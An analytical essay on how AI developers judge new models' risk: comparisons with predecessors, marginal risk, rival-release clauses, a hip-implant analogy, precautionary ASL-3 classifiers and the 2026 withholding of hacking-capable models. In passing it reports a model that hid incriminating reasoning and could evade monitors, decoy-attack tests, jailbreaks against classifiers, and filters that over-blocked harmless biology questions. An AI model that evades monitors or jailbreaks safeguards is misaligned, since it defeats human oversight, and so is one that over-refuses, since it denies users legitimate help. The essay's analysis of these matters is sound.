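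The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is good evidence that OpenAI improved its safeguards. The same company tested both models, so an error that affects both equally, such as a set of questions that is too easy, distorts the comparison less than it distorts either score alone.

Astra's fivefold improvement in refusals does not necessarily make it five times safer, because the harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and how much damage they can do when they succeed. If a successful attack with Astra did five times as much damage as one with Sol, the added damage would cancel out the improvement.

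Persistent attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried six times would have about a 41% chance of getting through at least once, the same as for a single attempt on Sol. After ten attempts, the chance would be 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that screen activity and teams that investigate abuse. A refusal rate on chosen test questions is very different from the probability of a serious attack.

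The tests with off-limits computers have a similar limitation. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoys nearby to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. It ran Sol without its production safeguards. Astra never attacked a decoy, but as with accident-free laboratories, a result of zero is strong evidence only if there were many tests.

Astra also did worse than Sol on some measures and better on others. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. But if monitors are worse at detecting Astra's misbehaviour, fewer flags are weaker evidence that Astra misbehaves less.

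Comparison with a weak predecessor can also make a new model look better than it is. Sol's 56% was a bad result, so a successor could do much better and still not be good enough. Developers also change their tests over time. In a change log for Astra's system card, OpenAI reported on 22 September 2026 that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations. It also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had configured the earlier run wrongly. After such changes, a comparison between generations remains meaningful only if the developer runs the revised test on the older model as well.

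### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for models with published weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
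2. Estimate the risk that exists without the open model.
3. Consider the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model that can explain how a pathogen spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues examined earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish this added (marginal) risk. This does not mean the risk was low. Much of the research had shown that a model could help with something harmful without checking how well people could already do it.

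Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release decision, because a developer can't prevent harm that would happen anyway. However, every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. In 2019, for example, OpenAI judged the largest GPT-2 against a smaller version it had published three months earlier.

Two developers can also justify their releases by pointing to each other. Suppose there are 10 serious cyberattacks a year. If one of two similar models comes out, there will be 30, and if both come out, there will be 31, because attackers need only one of them. A developer that expects its rival to release calculates that its own model will add one attack. The rival calculates the same, so both release. Together they add 21 attacks, although each can truthfully say that it added only one.

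The error is to treat the other company's decision as fixed when it has not yet published its weights. If it is still deciding, or could withdraw a hosted model, the two companies could prevent 21 attacks by both holding back. The calculation also implies that the first developer to release has a special responsibility, because its model accounts for nearly all the added harm in the example and removes most of the reason for others to wait.

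### When a rival releases without safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, covers the possibility that another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
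- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Fortune's summary fairly describes where the framework's clause on rival releases could lead, but the clause itself concerns the level of safeguards. The framework still requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

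The condition about overall risk is less demanding than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, the overall risk is already high and a second such model might add little to it. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a stronger constraint. If two companies both followed it, neither could undercut the other, so they could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

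Outsiders would struggle to check the comparison because companies keep many details of their safeguards secret. The public acknowledgement at least ensures that people know about the change. But OpenAI's internal safety group also considers rivals' deployments when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are enough, and the framework does not repeat the three conditions for that decision. A rival's release could therefore influence OpenAI's judgement without OpenAI invoking the clause.

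The wording in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, while slowing its work on new models, it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would revise the document.

Anthropic's policy once had a similar clause. In a footnote to its October 2024 version, it said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has an appendix on competitors that mostly commits the company to do more:

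| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
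| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly caused a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The commitments to delay also depend on clear or strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is level with it or ahead, which is the situation that worries people most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but does not commit to one.

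Another part of Anthropic's policy covers the argument for going ahead because others have. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and partly justifies its decision by its small contribution to that risk, it must publish how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its judgement. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must agree to the decision, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

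Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its marginal contribution is small. This is valuable because a reader who sees only the marginal figure cannot tell whether the overall risk is high or low. But the policy defines marginal risk analysis in terms of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and those risks are unavoidable only for a company that doesn't control them.

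OpenAI's clause limits how far its safeguards can fall relative to a rival's. Anthropic relies more on disclosure and approval, although it separately promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Neither company's rule would stop a gradual rise in risk across the industry, because each lets the company take other developers' conduct as given.

### How small increases add up

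Suppose a developer's first model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year. The company allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, so the second has a 1.1% chance and the third 1.21%. After ten such steps, the chance is about 2.6%. The company never decides whether that total increase is acceptable, because it compares each model only with the one before it.

| Increase allowed at each step | Risk after 10 steps, relative to the first model | After 20 steps |
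|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 20% | 6.2 times | 38 times |

Failure rates can also rise without a developer deliberately allowing it. If the first model fails 10% of a set of safety tests and the next fails 11%, the developer would need about 14,700 test questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most comparisons would therefore show "no significant change". If the failure rate kept growing by a tenth with each new model, the developer could get that result ten times in a row while the rate rose to 26%. About 90 questions for each model would then usually be enough to detect the difference between the newest model and the first.

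A developer can fix this with little effort by keeping the weights of an old model and running each new test on it, so that every new model can be compared with that same old model as well as with its immediate predecessor. Statisticians recommend a similar precaution in drug trials to prevent "biocreep", in which a series of drugs, each slightly worse than the one before, can end with a drug no better than a placebo.

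The same issue affects models that a developer derives from an earlier one, for example by compressing it or training it a little further. If the original was below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the derived model unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. That is sensible for one step, but for a chain of derived models, OpenAI should measure the increase from the last model it fully tested, because several insignificant increases can add up to a significant one.

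Risk doesn't have to rise from one model to the next. Astra refused far more harmful requests than Sol did, and if every generation improved that much on every measure, comparing each model with its predecessor would make the safety standard stricter each time. But a limit on how much risk each new model can add does not limit the total added over many generations.

### Medical devices and their ancestors

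Under a 1976 law, the United States uses this kind of comparison for medical devices. A company can sell many kinds of device once the FDA agrees that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If it works differently, the company has to show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company often doesn't need a clinical trial.

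The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and so on back to devices that were on sale before the law took effect. The FDA had never systematically assessed the safety of many of those devices. In 1996 the US Supreme Court repeated a lower court's remark that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety."

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such family tree, that of the ASR XL, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. The implant had a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup, and DePuy did not have to test it in a clinical trial before selling it. Its ancestry went back more than five decades and included 95 other devices. Among them were early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned in the 1970s in favour of designs with a plastic cup.

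DePuy recalled the ASR XL hip implant in 2010. By then, about 93,000 people worldwide had received it or a related version. Registry data showed that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years. Wear between the metal surfaces released cobalt and chromium particles, which could damage the surrounding tissue.

The comparison had two flaws. Each device was similar to the one before it, but many small changes in shape, size and material had accumulated, so the last was not necessarily similar to the first. Nobody was required to check how well the earlier devices had performed, either, so a new device could fully meet the equivalence test by resembling a bad one.

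Kadakia and colleagues examined how common this second problem was in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023). They studied 156 devices that had gone through the equivalence process and had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. The FDA reserves that class for faults that could reasonably cause serious injury or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. The recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have such a predicate.

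Companies had in turn used 104 of the recalled devices as predicates for 265 newer ones. Of those 104, 50 (48%) had at least one descendant that also had a Class I recall. The recall rate among the descendants themselves may differ, because one predicate can have several descendants.

A rough calculation shows what the 6.4 figure might mean for a new device. Suppose 1% of devices have a Class I recall, and that 44% of these and 7% of the others have a recalled predicate. Out of 10,000 devices, 737 would have a recalled predicate, and 44 of those, or 6%, would have a Class I recall themselves. Among the remaining 9,263, the rate would be 0.6%. A recalled predicate would then be a serious warning sign, although 94% of devices with one would still avoid such a recall. Kadakia and colleagues' results do not establish that the later devices inherited a fault from the earlier ones.

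The FDA has tried to correct both problems. In 2016 it ended the use of equivalence for metal-on-metal total hip replacements and required makers to show directly that the implants were safe and effective. In 2023 it proposed that companies avoid predicates with design-related recalls. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report by an Institute of Medicine committee, had already recommended replacing the equivalence process altogether.

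AI models are easier to compare with their predecessors than hip implants are, because a developer can test an old model and a new one side by side in an afternoon, whereas an implant takes years to fail. But the comparison is harder when a new model gains abilities that no earlier one had, a problem that doesn't arise with implants because a new hip does the same job as the old one. The record on medical devices is most relevant to incremental updates, where a developer is tempted to say that nothing important has changed.

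### Why developers compare anyway, and what fixed thresholds would add

Comparing a new product with an earlier one remains common because it often works. The FDA clears thousands of devices a year as equivalent to earlier ones, and most never have a serious recall. A full trial for each new version of a bandage or a wheelchair would waste money and delay useful improvements. Similarly, a developer that fixes a minor fault in a model learns little by repeating months of safety research.

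Developers also have no good way to measure a new model's absolute risk directly. Any estimate of the chance that Astra will contribute to a disaster involves guesses about criminals, defenders and luck. OpenAI could, however, measure the change from 59% to 91.5%. Critics who reject all relative evidence would often leave a developer with no evidence.

The main alternative is to judge every model against a fixed standard. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A developer can't avoid these thresholds by pointing out that last year's model was nearly as dangerous. All ten small steps in the earlier example would count towards the total.

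Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. Experiments must limit the control group to tools from 2021, which becomes more artificial every year. The standard may also require burdensome precautions for a model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download. OpenAI addresses this by considering rivals' deployments when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, which reintroduces the moving baseline at a later stage. A threshold also treats models just below and just above it very differently.

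Thresholds can also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Between those two revisions, it changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In 2024 it had downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, because it had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first set, did not require stronger safeguards. Some of these changes may be improvements. Anthropic records them in a public change log, so outsiders can at least compare the current thresholds with the original ones.

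On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, dismissed this the next day as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" (Downes, 2026). He is right if the companies that want to pass a limit can also move it, but a limit that changes can still stop a company if someone else has to approve the change.

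## Safeguards adopted because danger could not be ruled out

A fixed threshold helps only if a developer can tell whether a model has crossed it. Tests in biology and cybersecurity have often left this unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated a model as above a threshold when they could not show that it was below.

### Who has to prove what

Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a developer whose tests are inconclusive must add safeguards. If it waited for evidence of danger before adding them, it would release the model with only the usual protection.

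Anthropic adopted the rule in October 2024, in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until then it had relied on tests specified in advance. According to the policy's change log, those tests could miss new risks or be too strict, so Anthropic began requiring an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold.

In one of Anthropic's own experiments, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but no Anthropic model, while others had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives the internet group's score as 25% and the threshold for stricter safeguards as 2.8 times that, or 70%.

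| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the model's help | 63% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% |
| Improvement over the internet group | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Rough range of the improvement | 2.0 to 3.0 times | 1.2 to 2.1 times |
| If the developer waits for evidence of danger | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards |
| If the developer must rule danger out | Stricter safeguards | Usual safeguards |

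The ranges in the table are rough, because they treat the ± figures as the limits of what is plausible and ignore the uncertainty in the internet group's score. Opus 4's estimate was below the threshold, but the top of its range was not. The FDA's 2008 limits for diabetes drugs also applied to the top of each drug's range. Anthropic had other evidence about both models and did not base its decision on this trial alone.

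The rule also changes what a developer gains from testing. A company that waits for evidence of danger can release a model sooner by testing it less thoroughly. If the company has to rule danger out, poor tests mean it must keep the safeguards, so it has a reason to test better. But it also has a reason to declare a danger ruled out on weak evidence, especially when the safeguards are expensive.

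No test can prove that a model is harmless, so a developer still has to decide how much doubt to tolerate. Requiring safeguards whenever danger cannot be ruled out will also put them on many harmless models, which can still be worthwhile if their burden is small compared with the harm they might prevent.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 standard

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it had released every model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic theft. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

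Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without knowing whether the model needed them. Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company therefore "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". It said it acted before it was sure because it wanted the protections ready before a model definitely needed them, and because it expected to need practice in improving them.

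The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers and block anything that could help with a biological weapon. Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. It mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections across many questions. Anthropic reasoned that making a weapon takes many steps over a long time, so an attacker gains little from a single fact such as the chemical formula for sarin.

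Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, watched for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and let some vetted customers bypass the classifiers. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One control restricts how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, this restriction would make them slower to steal and give Anthropic more time to notice.

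The classifiers needed extra computing power, which Anthropic called moderate, and they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic kept the right to "remove or adjust" the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Anthropic's description of the move as a "precautionary and provisional action", but accuses the company of breaking an earlier promise. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped that commitment in March 2025 and promised instead to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. A spokesperson replied that the company had a defined process for changing its policy, which required the board's approval.

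The criticism matters because Anthropic also had to rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. It had published a broad description of the abilities that would require ASL-4, but not the detailed warning signs it had promised, so outsiders had little to check its judgement against. On 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed ASL-3 so that the standard no longer required protection against theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak than through stolen weights.

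### Which later models kept the standard

Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for any model whose general abilities are similar or greater, as measured by automated tests.

| Model | Biological safeguards | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | ASL-2 | Only modest improvement on Sonnet 3.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | Less capable |
| Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | ASL-3 | At least about as capable as Opus 4 |
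| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Broader classifiers, which at first blocked almost all biology | Could significantly help someone making a biological weapon |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | The same expanded safeguards as Fable 5 | Could help make known weapons, but probably not new ones |

Haiku 4.5 came fairly close to the ASL-3 threshold on one virology task, scoring 0.76 against a threshold of 0.8. On a multiple-choice virology exam, every model beat the human experts' 22%, including models that Anthropic left under ASL-2, so beating the experts on that exam cannot help a developer decide which models need more protection.

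Opus 4 became a precedent for Anthropic's later models. Anthropic now only had to establish whether each new model was about as capable as Opus 4, not whether it could help make a weapon. It kept its expensive weapon-planning trials for weaker models, whose safety level was still in doubt, and did not run one on Opus 4.6. Anthropic used Opus 4 as the standard even though, in February 2026, nine months after releasing it, the company still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk the model posed.

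Anthropic does not seem to have withdrawn any safeguard because a model turned out not to need it, but it has changed several for other reasons. In May 2025 it described offline monitoring, which checks past conversations for misuse, as an important backstop. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. It also allowed exemptions from the classifiers for up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, for government users with security clearance, and for a few hundred others.

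The largest loosening came with Fable 5. At its launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5% of sessions triggered any of the model's safeguards. But people asking about biology had trouble avoiding them. Constantin (2026), in *Access versus catastrophe*, quotes a user's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model answered instead.

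On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced improved classifiers that cut these substitutions by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the rules over several weeks to allow more harmless questions, but continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) attributes the change to better classifiers, not to new evidence that the model was safe. The company still believed that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities they could not get elsewhere. Starting with an overly broad filter had let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise one.

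By September, Anthropic was no longer justifying its safeguards only by its inability to rule out danger. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. This shows that Anthropic was right to expect the ability in later models, though not that Opus 4 had it sixteen months earlier.

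The same uncertainty arose at the next threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell below it because the model could not replace scarce experts. The company later treated Opus 5.5 the same way, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). A strict "cannot rule out" rule would arguably have put both models above the threshold. The practical difference may have been small, because Anthropic's planned response was to protect against more kinds of use, and the expanded safeguards already did some of this.

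### The safeguard that was partly switched off

From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the systems that Anthropic's contractors used to rate and test its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access to these systems. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have been hired by one of the outside firms that supplied the contractors.

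Anthropic later had another of its models search everything people had typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, another 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and the remaining 62 came from neither source.

This failure was an accidental test of what happens without the classifiers. The small number of unexplained conversations is reassuring, but only mildly, because contractors doing paid tasks are not like the public and anyone planning an attack might have disguised their questions. The failure is better evidence about Anthropic's checks than about the danger, since the company adopted the classifiers as a precaution and then did not notice for eleven months that a large group of people was using its models without them.

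### OpenAI applies the rule to biology and hacking

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching its High threshold for biology, and described plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

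OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyberattacks. The company's account doesn't show that the safeguards improved as fast as the models' hacking abilities.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and discussion with experts. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to training and testing, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. It cited its June 2025 work on biology as an example and wrote, "We are applying the same principle here."

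This is unusually clear evidence of a company following its own precedent. OpenAI applied the same principle as before, but the burden was greater this time because the Critical threshold also covers development, so the company had to interrupt its own research.

OpenAI soon resolved its doubt, concluding by 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Hacking ability is easier to test than the ability to build biological weapons, because researchers can ask a model to break into a real browser on an isolated computer. They can't ask anyone to build a biological weapon, so they have to use substitute tasks and argue about what the results mean.

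### What Anthropic concluded in February 2026

When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, it reviewed how the policy had worked since 2023. It considered ASL-3 a success because the requirement had pushed the company to develop better classifiers, and the company had implemented the whole standard at a reasonable cost.

Anthropic also credited its policy with influencing other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and some companies later introduced their own classifiers against biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies with such frameworks. Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit, because it was the first to publish one and many companies modelled theirs on it, though rivals facing the same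 risks might have written similar ones anyway.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. This mostly did not happen. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

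Uncertainty about the danger was enough for Anthropic to adopt safeguards itself, but it was a weak argument for asking others to adopt them. A government reluctant to regulate can easily dismiss a company that says it can't tell whether its model is dangerous. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and economic growth, so better evidence might not have been enough.

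### What the new policy loosened

Williams and Freund compare version 3.0 with the policy it replaced.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such commitment |
| Future safeguards | Anthropic described requirements for two levels above its current models | It describes them only for the next level |
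| Protecting weights from governments | Anthropic committed to this for more dangerous models | It recommends this for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic had to show it had reduced the risks once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, and a recommendation that the industry make a strong safety argument |
| ASL-3 protections | In force | Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them |

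Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and could afford, and loosened commitments that could have become very expensive. It did not want to pause while less careful companies continued, and it doubted that it could meet some of the higher standards. The think tank RAND had described the strictest of its security levels for model weights as "currently not possible".

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a serious weakness of the "cannot rule out" rule. The rule works best when safeguards are cheap, but the most dangerous abilities will probably need the most expensive ones.

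Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the new version, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment. They came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected the company to pause and thought it better to be honest about that. They also welcomed the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain its overall view of the danger every three to six months. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

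The reports are only useful if their arguments are good. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that Anthropic did not adequately support the claim. That doesn't show the risk was high, but a "cannot rule out" rule is meant to catch this kind of gap.

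A company can also avoid the rule by redefining the threshold. Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy by July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a revised threshold for novel weapons among the changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this threshold covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and leaves out other ways it might help develop such weapons. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not meet the revised threshold.

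Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects companies to reword one if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act cautiously if an obviously risky model stays just below it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a release is waiting.

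### Safety frameworks become law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all build on the companies' voluntary frameworks. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they make a significant change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

This makes it harder for a company to abandon a safeguard quietly, but California lets developers choose their own thresholds and decide how to handle unclear results. The EU's code of practice comes closer to the "cannot rule out" rule because it calls on developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so regulators cannot necessarily enforce a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

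### When a precaution becomes a habit

Anthropic called its safeguards for Opus 4 provisional but never publicly settled whether the model needed them. It had little reason to, because stronger models soon replaced Opus 4, and a conclusive trial could at most have let the company remove safeguards from an old product. It was a better use of the money to study smaller models whose safety level was still undecided.

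A habit like this can be reasonable. People wear seat belts without estimating the risk of each journey, because wearing one takes little effort and some trips are dangerous. ASL-3 was manageable, and models kept getting better at biology. By the time Anthropic concluded that its models could help make known weapons, it had been improving its classifiers for more than a year.

Adopting safeguards as a precaution becomes a mistake if nobody checks what harm they cause or whether they still work. The contractors' unfiltered access went unnoticed for eleven months. Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development after the August update, and the people who might have benefited from that research had no say in the decision. Anthropic responded to complaints about blocked questions, but blocked questions are easier to notice than drugs that were never developed.

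Opus 4 will also become a worse standard of comparison over time. If other developers publish the weights of equally capable models without similar protection, the classifiers on Anthropic's cheaper models will prevent less harm, because attackers can use the unprotected models instead. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic will have spent years applying safeguards to models that posed little danger.

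Anthropic could have set a condition for ending the precaution. In the weapon-planning trial, Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and the threshold was 70%. If 63% was its true score, a trial with about three and a half times as many participants would have narrowed the range to ± 7%, with its upper end at the threshold. Anthropic would still have had to judge how well a written plan predicts what somebody could do in a laboratory.

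## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: models held back in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave it only to selected organisations that build or defend software. The company said the public would not get a model like it until safeguards could detect and block such a model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic had set no such test for ending the precautions it placed on Opus 4 the year before.

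### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in their systems before criminals or hostile governments had an equally good model. It offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

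An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to crash it or take it over. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview on flaws in the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times.

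The 181 exploits used flaws that Firefox's maker had already fixed in the next version, and the test left out the browser's "sandbox", a barrier that limits the damage from a successful attack, so they were not ways to break into an up-to-date browser. But Anthropic ran the same experiment on both models, so the result is strong evidence of a large jump in ability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

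In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully updated programs. Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning. That is more worrying than a similar result with experts, because it suggests that the model could enable more people to carry out attacks.

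Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws that Anthropic considered serious. Outside experts reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89% of them. Software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by then, which was a good reason not to release the model to everyone.

It also made Anthropic's claims hard to check, since describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some of its secret reports. After the maintainers fix a flaw, Anthropic can publish the report and anyone can confirm that it matches the fingerprint from April, though a match doesn't show that the report is any good. A developer could use the same method to record its predictions before a release without revealing them.

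The decision was still precautionary because Anthropic had shown what the model could do, but not that a general release would help attackers more than defenders.

Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. It promised a public report on the project within 90 days, but it did not say how well the safeguards had to work or how many flaws its partners had to fix before a wider release.

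### How the decision compares with GPT-2

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Sample texts and a list of possible misuses | Working exploits and previously unknown flaws, a few of which outsiders could check |
| How soon others caught up | Two students published a replication after six months | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its own model after four months |
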